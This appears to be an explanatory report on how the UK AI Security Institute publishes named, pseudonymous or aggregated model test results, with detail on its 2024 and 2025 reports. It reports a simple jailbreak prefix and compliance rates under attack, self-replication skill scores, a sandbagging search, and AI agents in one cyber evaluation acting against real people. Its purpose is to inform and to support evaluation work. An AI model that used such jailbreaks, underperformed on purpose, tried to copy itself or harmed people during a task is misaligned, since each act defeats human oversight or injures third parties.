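# Anonymised and aggregated model results in the UK AI Security Institute's reports

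## How the institute gets access to models and chooses what to publish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body inside the British government that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It looks for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, and for weak points in the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with harmful requests. Developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, grant it access by agreement and can withhold it. Some of the institute's results have appeared under the model's name, others under a colour, a letter or a code word, and others only as an average or a trend across many models. These averages and trends show how AI in general is doing but very little about any one product.

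### Status and history

The institute grew out of an earlier government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a November 2023 letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee chair that the taskforce was becoming a more permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), a later technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that it would be called the AI Security Institute. He said the new name better fitted its focus on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

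The AI Security Institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government moved it to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, under a reorganisation set out in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute has over 100 technical staff and offers recruits "priority access to top models". Its tests cover chemistry and biology, hacking, AI systems' ability to act on their own over long tasks, the strength of safeguards, and effects on people, such as persuasion and emotional dependence.

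The institute has no power over whether a model is released. Its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it is not a regulator, does not aim to designate any system "safe" and is not responsible for release decisions. The AI Safety Institute (2024) repeated those limits in its published approach to evaluations and called its work a secondary check. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an AI Security Institute blog post from October 2024, adds that independent testing was still too new a science to certify anything.

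A bad result changes something only if somebody acts on it, such as the developer, a minister, a customer or a journalist. Customers and journalists can act only on what the institute publishes.

### The path of a test

The institute cannot test every model that companies release. Its 2024 policy was to choose models by a rough estimate of risk, based on how much computing power went into training a model and how widely the developer planned to release it.

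The developer has to agree, at least for the tests that matter most. The institute can run its automated tests on a model that is already on the market, but only the developer can supply an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards switched off. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by Kanishka Narayan (2025), a technology minister, described testing before and after release "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers". The AI Safety Institute announced in its February 2024 progress report that pre-deployment testing, which happens before public release, had begun.

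The October 2024 post contains a list of what an outside tester needs from a company:

- the version headed for release, and alongside it a "helpful only" version without the training that makes a model refuse;
- the ability to turn safeguards on and off;
- a way to train the model further on particular tasks;
- regular technical discussions with the company staff who know the model best, including their own test results.

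The reason to ask for a version that never refuses is that refusals hide ability. A model that declines to write attack code scores zero on a hacking test even if it could have written the code, and an attacker who later gets around the refusal will find out whether it could. Two developers have provided much of what is on the list. In the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, staff credited Anthropic and OpenAI with in-depth access that included non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

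The AI Security Institute designs and reviews its experiments before a model arrives, because the release may then be only days away. It also drafts much of the report in advance, including the headline statements it expects to make. In 2024 the institute described three tiers of testing, which it called a work in progress. The first is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, a second tier adds hand-built attacks and some expert probing, which take another week or two. The third can take several weeks and may include studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model's help. A developer that hands over a model late therefore limits how deep the testing can go before release. As one remedy, the institute was considering testing a "proxy", an earlier model close enough to the final one. This would make it slightly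 less clear which model a report should name, since the tested model would not be quite the same as the released one.

Staff at the institute work in groups that see only the information they need, and they use one set of code names for the main AI companies and another for each pre-deployment exercise. These measures are meant to stop commercially sensitive information from leaking during a test. Hiding a name in a finished report is a separate decision and needs its own reason.

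In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people, and it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The institute shares findings with the developer, before release if time allows, so that the company can fix the weaknesses testers found. It also shares them with national security partners and counterparts abroad, as the government explained in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). It publishes findings last, if at all. In December 2025, when it published its first report on trends across models, the institute acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared results "primarily"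 within government and with AI companies. The same document reports that it had tested over 30 models since 2023. The titles and summaries in its blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, name five tested models up to that date: OpenAI's o1 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. Five is a minimum, since the full posts and papers may well name more, but the comparison gives some idea of how much the institute had not published.

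### What the institute keeps back, and why

The AI Safety Institute set out its general rule for publication in February 2024. It said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also said it kept the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

That rule covers three things that are easy to confuse: the model's identity, the details of the test tasks, and the result.

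The government's stated reasons for withholding a model's identity are partly commercial. After Google DeepMind gave the institute early access to its Gemini 3 model, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for theirs. In his written answer of 14 January, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities", and that the institute aims to publish results where it can. The same minister made an exception in October 2026, when he announced that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, without listing every other model under test (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Some developers had withheld new models from the institute a few weeks earlier, so he had an obvious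 interest in showing that access continued.

There are good reasons to keep test tasks secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass them, and a list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one. Neither reason applies to model names, so the institute could name the models it tested while keeping every biology question secret.

A result may be sensitive if it reveals a danger that nobody has yet dealt with. In its October 2024 post, the institute said it was still working out how to share findings that might be relevant to national security, even with the developer. Other results are dangerous only when published with the model's name, because saying that a particular model has a particular weakness in its safeguards invites attacks on it. This reason for withholding the name no longer applies once the developer has fixed the weakness,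 whereas a commercial objection to being named may last indefinitely.

"Commercial and security sensitivities" stretches over all three. From the outside it is often impossible to tell which of them decided a given case.

It is also unclear how much say a developer has over publication. The 2024 policy lists grounds for restricting a result but doesn't specify who applies them. The founding paper hints at a motive. It says that competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what AI companies can tell one another, and that the institute "could act as a trusted intermediary" among them. Such an intermediary has to be careful with what each company gives it. In October 2024 the institute wrote that it still needed to work out with companies how much information to share, enough for others to trust its results without exposing its full methods.

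Since then there have been more formal agreements. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, mentioned a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications, and government memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee chair, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, his successor, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute "maintains long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers". These public statements leave open whether a developer sees a draft before publication, can ask for its name to be removed, or can stop a report altogether.

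### Four ways to report a result

Suppose the institute gives the same 100 hacking tasks to three models from three developers, and the models solve 20, 50 and 80 of them. Readers will learn different things depending on how the institute reports these results.

The institute can name the models in its results. Readers then know which model got each score, can compare it with the developer's own claims, and know which company to question. The institute named models in May 2026, when it published results from two simulated network attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*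 (2026) reported these figures.

The institute can use pseudonyms. If it reports that Model A solved 20 tasks, Model B 50 and Model C 80, readers can see how far apart the models are but not which companies made them. The institute used colours this way in May 2024 and letters in December 2025, when it disclosed that an expert had needed about 40 times as much effort to jailbreak "Model B" (get past its safeguards) as to jailbreak another leading system. The two were released six months apart. Pseudonyms also make it hard to follow a model over time, unless the institute uses the same label in its next publication. Some results have no label at all. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported a result that no company had to explain, because it described the model only as "an LLM" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). The model recommended a diplomatic career 93% of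 the time to an imaginary teenager with affluent parents, and 13% of the time to the same teenager with less affluent ones.

A patient reader may be able to work out the name behind a pseudonym (re-identification) if the report gives a release month, or a score that the developer has published in its own documents.

Aggregation is the third way. An average hides the spread of scores, since models scoring 20, 50 and 80 have the same average as three models scoring 50. It can also rise when no model has improved. If the model scoring 20 drops out of the next round, the average goes from 50 to 65. A best-so-far line shows the highest score that any model had reached by each date, so it would show the 80 and leave out the other two models. Aggregates are good at showing direction. In 2024 the institute reported that the accuracy of a set of models on 101 microbiology questions had gone from about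 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and readers hardly need the models' names to see why that matters.

Aggregates also don't always hide individual models' scores. If an average covers only two models and the institute has told each developer its own model's score, each can work out the other's by subtraction. With three models, two of the developers would have to share their scores to work out the third.

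The institute can also combine aggregated and named results. In May 2026 it reported a trend across frontier models, whose capacity for long cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months according to its February estimate, and named the two models that had exceeded the trend.

The last option is to publish nothing. A reader who finds no report on a model cannot tell whether the institute never tested it, tested it and found little, or found something it decided to withhold.

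### Two claims about unnamed results

The argument for leaving models unnamed is that developers stay willing to give the institute access to their systems, while the public still learns what it needs to know about the state of AI. One objection is that this shields companies from having to answer for particular models.

Officials have explained developers' cooperation without crediting anonymity. A minister told Parliament in June 2026 that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", in an exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Beaumont gave the rigour of the testing as the reason. The claim that anonymity encourages cooperation therefore rests on an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a company that is free to withdraw probably cares how its published results will look.

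The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) argued that the voluntary approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe, and called for statutory powers to replace it. It objected to the voluntary approach as a whole more than to missing names, but the two are connected, because outsiders with no right to see the results depend on what the AI Security Institute chooses to publish. Parliament has sometimes had difficulty questioning the institute in person. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter dated 7 September 2026, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

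## Five models reported under colour names, May 2024

On 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul, the institute published its first technical blog post about its tests, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024). The post gives results for five large language models "released by major labs" under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. All five were already in public use. AISI ran the tests in April, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), published the same day.

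### What the institute tested and found

Experts wrote more than 600 questions for the chemistry and biology test, and the institute kept them private. The questions covered textbook biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry and the automation of laboratory work. Some imitated a novice and contained misconceptions that the model had to spot, while others used specialist jargon. All were open-ended rather than multiple choice. For comparison, people with PhDs or relevant work experience also answered the questions, with web search and up to an hour per question. Few of these experts took part. For example, two answered each textbook biology question, and 11 divided the advanced biology questions among themselves.

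Red, Purple and Blue did about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete or partly complete answers more often than the experts or the other models. Purple did better than the experts at proposing experiments in advanced biology, where it suggested specific versions of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. The models did worse than the experts at writing code for lab robots, and sometimes invented function names.

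Yellow's poor result calls for some caution because a language model graded the answers. It almost never accepted an answer that human graders had marked wrong, but it sometimes disagreed with them about which answers were partly right. Its agreement with humans, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yellow differed from the other models in its partly right answers, so its result depends on the grade that the automated grader assigned least reliably.

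For the cyber test, the institute used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player finds a piece of text hidden in a computer system. It took 83 from a public competition for high school students and 12 from one for university students. Each model had three tries at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. The most capable models solved more than half of the school challenges. On the university challenges, they sometimes worked out what a program did by taking it apart, but they made no progress on the other types of problem. Models might have seen public challenges and their solutions during training, so the institute also wrote 10 new ones. Scores on these were comparable, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain the results. The institute charted each model's cyber scores but didn't mention any colour in the text. According to the Data Phoenix newsletter article *AISI finds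 leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, three of four tested models could solve the school challenges.

The third area was agents, meaning models that carry out a series of actions on a computer by themselves. The institute connected the models to tools such as a file editor and a Python interpreter, which runs code. It first checked this set-up on GAIA, a public collection of tasks for AI assistants. The set-up scored 25%, compared with 32% for the best one at the time. This check matters because bad tools would lower a capable model's score.

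Short tasks, such as fixing a fault on a Linux machine, would take an expert software engineer less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web app, could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones, although some attempts reached early milestones. They made good plans for the long tasks but failed to test their work or correct early mistakes. Green completed less than 10% of the short tasks, and the institute didn't assess it on the long ones.

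The safeguards test covered Red, Purple, Blue and Green. The institute asked these models harmful questions, some from a public collection called HarmBench and some of its own, first plainly and then with a simple attack. Some attacks inserted the question into a prepared prompt, and others used a few automatic steps to write a new prompt for each question. To show how easy such attacks can be, the institute gave the example of telling a model to begin its answer with "Sure, I'm happy to help".

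Without an attack, Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's own harmful questions. The lowest rate for any model was 8%, according to Data Phoenix. With a single attack attempt, the models' rates rose to between 56% and 100%. With five attempts, all four models complied at least once on almost every question. The attacks also didn't seem to make the answers worse, since the models answered harmless questions on similar subjects about as accurately with the attacks as without them.

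The institute used a different attack for each model, so the scores after an attack are a poor basis for ranking the models. A model that complied less often may have had stronger safeguards, or it may have faced a weaker attack.

The table gives the main results by colour, leaving out the cyber test.

| Model | Chemistry and biology, compared with experts | Short agent tasks completed | Private harmful questions answered without an attack |
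|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar overall, better on some topics | 20–40% | 8–28% |
| Blue | Similar | 20–40% | 8–28% |
| Red | Similar | Not reported | 8–28% |
| Green | Marginally weaker | Less than 10% | Up to 28% |
| Yellow | More partial or incomplete answers | Not reported | Not reported |

These results are for models from spring 2024. In December 2025 AISI reported that frontier models had far surpassed PhD holders in biology. Safeguards had changed less. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way, although it took them longer.

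### What a reader can learn from constant colours

Each colour refers to the same model throughout, so readers can combine a model's results across tests. Purple knew about as much chemistry and biology as the experts, beat them at devising some experiments, was one of the two best agents, and answered almost every harmful question within five attempts. Green was less capable than Purple but the most willing to answer harmful questions when nobody had tried to trick it. One model with both expert knowledge and weak safeguards is more worrying than two models with one of those traits each, and readers could not have told these cases apart if the institute had published only averages or had relabelled the models for each test.

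The models can also be roughly ranked, with Purple and Blue at the top, Green some way below them, and Yellow probably last. Red is harder to place because it matched the experts on the science questions but has no agent results. The institute said that for some problems it had concentrated on "a subset of the most capable models", but that doesn't quite explain why it tested Green as an agent and not Red.

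These results don't help anyone choose a product. Green answered more than a quarter of some harmful questions without any trickery, but a school that wanted to avoid it could not find out which chatbot it was.

The developers learned more than the public did, because the institute shared detailed findings with each of them about its own model. A developer could presumably match those findings to a colour and then see from the charts how its model compared with the other four, which were unnamed.

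Outsiders could narrow down the candidates a little. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* quoted the BBC's technology editor, Zoe Kleinman, who doubted that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. She was almost certainly right, because the companies had announced both only the week before the post, and the institute had run its tests in April on models already available to the public. A reader could also have run the public tests on the likely candidates and compared the scores with the charts. HarmBench without an attack would have been the easiest to reproduce, since it required none of the institute's private questions or attacks. But a match would have been weak evidence, because two models can have similar scores and developers keep updating their products.

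AISI reported results for five models in May 2024, but in a later post it wrote that it had reported results for "4 large language models from major companies". It may have meant the four in the safeguards test, or the number may be a mistake.

### Possible reasons for leaving out the names

The institute gave no reason in the post. It wrote "models are anonymised" in brackets and went on to describe its methods.

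All five models were on the market, so secrecy about unreleased products can't explain the anonymity. The institute's attacks used only the standard access that any customer has, so it probably didn't need the developers' permission, and anonymity is unlikely to have been a condition of access to these five models.

The closest the AI Safety Institute came to stating a reason was a general rule it had published in February, which allowed it to withhold proprietary, sensitive or national security information. National security could explain some of the anonymity. Naming Purple would have shown people with bad intentions which product was best at devising biology experiments, and naming Green would have shown them which was least likely to refuse. But knowing that a certain model gives incomplete answers or struggles with student hacking exercises would not help anyone do much harm. The institute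 could not have named the models for those results alone while keeping the same colours throughout, because a reader who knew Purple's name in one test would know it in all of them. The "proprietary" part of the rule is harder to apply, because a score that anyone could get by questioning a product on sale is hardly a trade secret.

Other explanations are guesses. DailyAI, a news site, called it unusual for academic research to anonymise models and speculated that naming them would have put the government's relations with AI companies at risk. The timing makes this plausible, because a public ranking of the companies' products would have been awkward while the institute was trying to get them to hand over models before release. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in the progress report of "real engagement from the leading companies". But according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety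 Institute to open San Francisco branch*, Politico had reported that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the agreed access to their latest models before release.

The institute was new and its grader was imperfect, so it may also have been too unsure of its methods to rank companies in public. It called the results a snapshot, warned that they gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe", and was still setting up a panel of outside experts to review its future publications. But it could have printed the same warnings next to the models' names, as it did in joint reports later that year. Concern for relations with developers explains more than the other possible reasons, since it applies to every test and every model, but it is still an inference about motive.

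### How the press and critics responded

Computer Weekly reported that the institute had declined to name the models it had tested or the companies that made them. Most coverage mentioned the missing names briefly before discussing the jailbreaks.

Because the institute did not name the models, some reporters wrote about the industry as a whole. Wright (2024), in *AI guardrails tumble*, noted that the models were anonymous and then listed safety products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but had no way of knowing whether any of them had made a tested model. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the four models in the safeguards test as among "the most used" chatbots, which the institute had not claimed. DailyAI reported that all five models were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, although the institute had published safeguards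 results for only four. That mistake was easy to make because the institute's own summary referred to "all tested LLMs".

Wright's article also described a study that did name the models it tested. The study, led by a team at Flinders University in Australia and published in the *British Medical Journal*, examined whether chatbots would write health disinformation. Anthropic's Claude 2 refused every time, while GPT-4 (through ChatGPT), Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 refused only 5% of the time. Because the models were named, a reader could choose Claude 2 or ask the other three companies why theirs did worse.

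The Ada Lovelace Institute published its criticism of voluntary testing on 17 May, three days before the results, so it didn't discuss the colour names. It argued that companies could train their models on the test questions or pick the tests that suited them. It also objected that testers could usually question a model but not see its training data, which made dangerous abilities harder to find. Evaluators it had interviewed thought current practice served companies better than the public or regulators. Its main complaint was the government institute's lack of power over releases, which it compared to letting a drug company set the standards for its own medicines, with a regulator that cannot refuse approval.

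The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that small changes to a product can alter a model's behaviour unpredictably, so a test of one version may reveal little about the version people use. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which companies submit one model for testing and build their products on another. To guard against this, readers would need each model's name and version number, but the AI Security Institute published neither for the five models in its May results.

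The institute does not seem to have replied directly. Computer Weekly printed the criticism alongside passages from the institute's results post, where the institute wrote that it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in the real world. There the institute concedes one of the points but does not address the lack of legal powers.

On 28 May, in a report quoted by Computer Weekly, Members of Parliament asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had declined to make changes. They also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access. An answer would not have identified the five models reported under colour names, because the MPs asked about tests before release. The government responded in January 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it promised legislation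 to give the institute a statutory basis and said that work on access agreements was continuing. The legislation was meant to strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers", which is much weaker than the power to compel access that the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for.

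## The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025

On 18 December 2025, the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across models. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models, mainly large language models that companies released between 2022 and October 2025. It covers several subjects that the colour-coded post of May 2024 did not, such as self-replication, political persuasion and emotional dependence. But readers can learn less from it about any one model, because it has no colours that let them follow a model from test to test.

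The institute deliberately left out the names of models and companies. It wrote that it wanted to illustrate high-level trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and added in an appendix, "We do not label specific models or companies." It said it withheld details of the most dangerous test tasks to prevent misuse, but it gave no such reason for withholding the names.

The rule applies to results, and some names appear elsewhere without test scores. The institute named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of companies that had added new layers of safeguards. It also named Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial companions, in a chart of negative posts that users wrote during an outage.

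Two of the charts use data that were already public. To estimate how far open models (which anyone can download) trail closed ones, the institute used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do. The gap was about four months on Artificial Analysis's scores and at most eight on METR's. Both organisations publish scores under the models' names, but the institute plotted them without labels. Confidentiality can't explain that, and a likelier reason is that a government body didn't want to publish anything that looked like a league table of companies, even one readers could compile themselves.

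### Headline results

The table gives four of the main results. The later figures are for the best models of the time, so a typical model may have done worse.

| Ability | Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Length of task a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes, early 2023 | Over an hour, mid-2025 |
| Software work | Success on tasks that take a person over an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40%, mid-2025 |
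| Self-replication | Average success on 11 simplified tasks | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60%, mid-2025 |
| Biology knowledge | Score compared with people with PhDs | About 40% lower, 2022 | Up to 60% higher, 2025 |

The length of a hacking task is the time that experts estimate a human expert would need for it. For each model, the institute used a method from METR to work out the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It found that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, it grows about 2.8-fold in a year and about 11-fold over the 28 months from early 2023 to mid-2025. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so the true doubling time may have been shorter.

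A second measure of hacking sorts tasks by the experience a person would need. On apprentice-level tasks, the success rate of the best models rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in the third quarter of 2025. Earlier in 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks typically require more than ten years' experience. Models did much worse when a task had many stages. The institute built a network for models to attack in nine stages and published results for the first three. Models were getting better at the first stage but still seldom managed the second or third.

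Self-replication means a model copies itself to other computers. The tasks imitate parts of that process, such as passing the identity checks at a financial service or buying computing power from a cloud company. Two closed models scored over 60% by the second quarter of 2025. The institute warned that the tasks were simplified and that success on them didn't guarantee success in the real world. It had also seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

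The scores for separate skills show more clearly what remained difficult. The top score was 84% for obtaining computing power, 80% for obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), 46% for copying the model onto a new machine and 70% for keeping it running there. If one model had all four scores, each score was its chance of completing that step, and the steps were independent, it would complete all four about 22% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, because each score is an average over different tasks and the top scores may belong to different models.

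The report's biology results are easy to misread because they are relative figures. Experts with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the institute's biology questions, so a model that did 60% better scored about 61%. The institute also found that people without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus if they used a frontier model instead of the internet alone. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54%, which is a large improvement but less than three times the original rate.

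### How a best-so-far line works

Each chart is based on repeated attempts at the same tasks, usually ten per task. A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores 30% on that task, and its overall score is the average across tasks. The institute also calculated a standard error, which indicates how much an average might differ if it had used other tasks of the same kind. If the scores on 100 tasks have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 40 divided by the square root of 100, or 4 points. The institute advised readers not to give small differences much weight.

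It then drew best-so-far lines, which show the highest score achieved by any model released up to each date. A new model raises the line only if it beats every earlier one.

Here is an invented example with three developers, A, B and C, which release two models each.

| Order of release | Developer | Score | Best-so-far line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | B | 35 | 35 |
| 3 | A | 30 | 35 |
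| 4 | C | 25 | 35 |
| 5 | B | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | C | 45 | 50 |

In this example, the line depends only on Developer B after the first release, and Developer C never affects it. The line therefore doesn't show that C's score rose by 20 points between its two models, the biggest improvement of any developer, or that Developer A has fallen well behind.

The line also never goes down, so it would stay at 50 even if B took its best model off the market or replaced it with a worse one. A flat stretch can mean that progress has stopped, that other developers are catching up, or that the institute hasn't tested the newest models.

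Developers can also affect the results by withholding access to a model. If B had kept its second model from the institute, the line would have ended at 45, and C would have set the record. Readers would have seen slower progress without being able to tell that a model was missing. The institute cautioned that its results might not include all recent models, but the charts don't show which ones it left out.

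A line showing the best score so far suits dangerous abilities because an attacker needs only one capable model. It would be a poor way to report safeguards, since an attacker looks for the weakest product and readers can learn little about that product from the highest score.

The wording of the results can hide how few models achieved them. The institute listed as a milestone that "models can now complete hour-long software tasks with >40% success". In the invented example, one could similarly write that models now score 50, although only one of the three developers has a model that does.

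The measured pace can differ from the real one. The highest of several uncertain scores tends to be slightly inflated by luck, which raises the line a little, but not nearly enough to explain a rise from 5% to 60%. The institute also placed each model at its original release date, even when it had tested a later version. For some models from before 2025, this probably made the early scores too high and the rise since then too gentle, as the institute acknowledged.

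A model's results also depend on the tools around it. The institute spent two weeks improving the software that one leading model used for hacking tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model itself. In a mid-2026 blog post, the institute reported that allowing models more computing power during a test changes both their scores and how fast the frontier appears to move. A different testing method could therefore give a doubling time other than eight months.

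### Working out the names from release dates

The charts contain more than lines. In the PDF edition, by D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues (2025), several also have unlabelled points for single models:

- The charts of success on software tasks, the length of hacking tasks and success on hacking tasks place models by release date. They use different markers for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and for other models.
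- The self-replication chart does the same and also separates models with open weights from closed ones.
- The chart of the nine-stage network has one row for each model, along an axis that runs from 2022 to 2025.

Some other charts identify models or companies by letter, including the breakdown of self-replication skills, which shows Models A to E, and charts about safeguards and persuasion. The institute didn't say whether Model A is the same model in different charts. A reader can compare one model's skills within the self-replication chart, but can't safely combine those results with any others, whereas readers of the May 2024 post could combine results for Purple or Green.

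Release dates do little to hide a model's identity because they are public. If only one major developer released a model in March, anyone with a list of releases can make a good guess at which model a March point on a chart represents. If five developers each released a model in April, a random guess about an April point has a one in five chance of being right. The other markers narrow this down. If only one of the five was a reasoning model with open weights, a point with both markers has one candidate.

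The way the charts are drawn makes the models somewhat harder to identify. The axes are marked only in years, so a reader has to estimate a point's month from its position and could be far enough off to pick the wrong release. Notes on some charts help the reader a little by giving the quarter in which a model first passed a threshold. The reader may also overlook a model that a smaller developer released in the same month. Most of the tests are private, so a developer won't have published a matching score that would confirm the guess. An exception is the chart of results on SWE-bench, a public set of programming problems, which outsiders can compare with published scores.

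Specialists who follow every release, including competitors, are the most likely to identify the anonymised models. A developer can look for its own model first, because the institute shares findings with it, which leaves fewer candidates for the remaining points. Ordinary customers are the least likely to try. If the aim was to keep rivals from learning about one another's models, the release dates undermine it, but the missing names still keep most of the public from learning which company made each model.

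A developer that releases a model in a quiet month is easier to identify than one that releases in a crowded month, even if their scores are the same. Models that set records are also easier to identify, because each one sits at a step in the line and often attracts attention when it comes out. Slower developers are better hidden, and they don't appear at all on charts that show only the line.

### What readers can and cannot learn from it

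The trends are useful evidence of how fast AI is improving. They come from a government body that has private test questions and compares models with human experts, and they point the same way in several fields. A minister deciding whether to spend more on protecting hospitals from hackers needs to know what the best models can do and how soon they might do more, but has less need to know their names. The same is true of a citizen judging whether the government takes AI seriously enough.

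The dates when models first passed a threshold are especially helpful. The best models overtook the experts on biology questions in the first quarter of 2024 and on chemistry questions in the third. In the second quarter of 2025, a model first beat experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs, on two of three kinds of task. Officials can use findings like these to see when an old assumption has stopped being true, such as that only trained scientists can give good advice on a failing experiment.

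A buyer, such as a hospital choosing between two AI systems, needs to know how each one performed, which a trend across 30 models doesn't show. Knowing that the best model completes 50% of some set of tasks doesn't help the hospital if it can't tell whether that model is one of the two.

A regulator with only the public version could use the trends to decide that AI-assisted hacking deserves more attention, but not to decide which company to question. It also couldn't check a developer's claims about a product against the institute's scores. People who use chatbots at home can't tell whether the institute tested the model they use.

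Some of the findings apply to every model tested. The institute reported that every frontier model it was then testing beat human experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. A regulator can reasonably start by assuming that both findings hold for any leading model. But the institute didn't publish a list of the models it had tested, so nobody can be certain that they hold for a particular product.

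The institute shares its results within government, so ministers are not limited to the public version. Leaving out the names therefore hurts people outside government most, and they are also the ones who could put pressure on a company by buying something else or questioning it in public.

None of this shows that developers would have accepted a version that named the models. The tests included unreleased models and models with different safeguards from the public version, which the institute could get only with the developers' help. If naming them had made developers less willing to cooperate, later trend data would have had gaps. But many of the models had been on the market for a year or more, and the institute could have named those and left the others anonymous. Its decision to name none of them suggests that it wanted to avoid comparisons altogether, not only to protect its access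 to new models.

### What the government said it was for, and how others read it

In its factsheet, the AI Security Institute listed the report's aims as stronger transparency, better public understanding and a more responsible debate about AI. It also expected the results to inform policy and guide its work with developers, and it hoped to build trust by giving the public "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI development. It did not list helping people compare products or holding particular companies to account.

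The trends serve public understanding quite well and transparency less well. They make the institute's work and the general state of the technology more visible, but do little to make any developer more transparent.

The UK government said in its press release that the results were neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, and that they were not meant as policy recommendations. It described one of the headline findings inaccurately, writing that the expert-level hacking task required "up to 10 years of experience", whereas the institute had written that such tasks typically need more than ten.

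The press release also said that companies were making "huge strides" on safeguards, while acknowledging that protection varied between them. Eight days later, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025) described safeguards as lagging behind growing risks. The institute's own summary was that safeguards were improving but vulnerabilities remained. Its figures don't show whether abilities or safeguards were advancing faster, because it measured abilities by success on tasks and safeguards by how long an expert took to break them. Both descriptions also depend on which companies one has in mind. If the report had named them, a reporter could have said which had made great progress and which hadn't.

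*Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, focuses on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Despite the headline, the article's opening makes clear that models had done this when prompted. The institute had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, but it warned that its monitoring might miss some cases.

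Industry had no obvious complaint. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, published a long and mostly neutral summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In it, techUK mentions that the results were aggregated and that the level of protection "varies substantially across developers", but doesn't ask which developers had the weaker protection.

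### No second edition after almost a year

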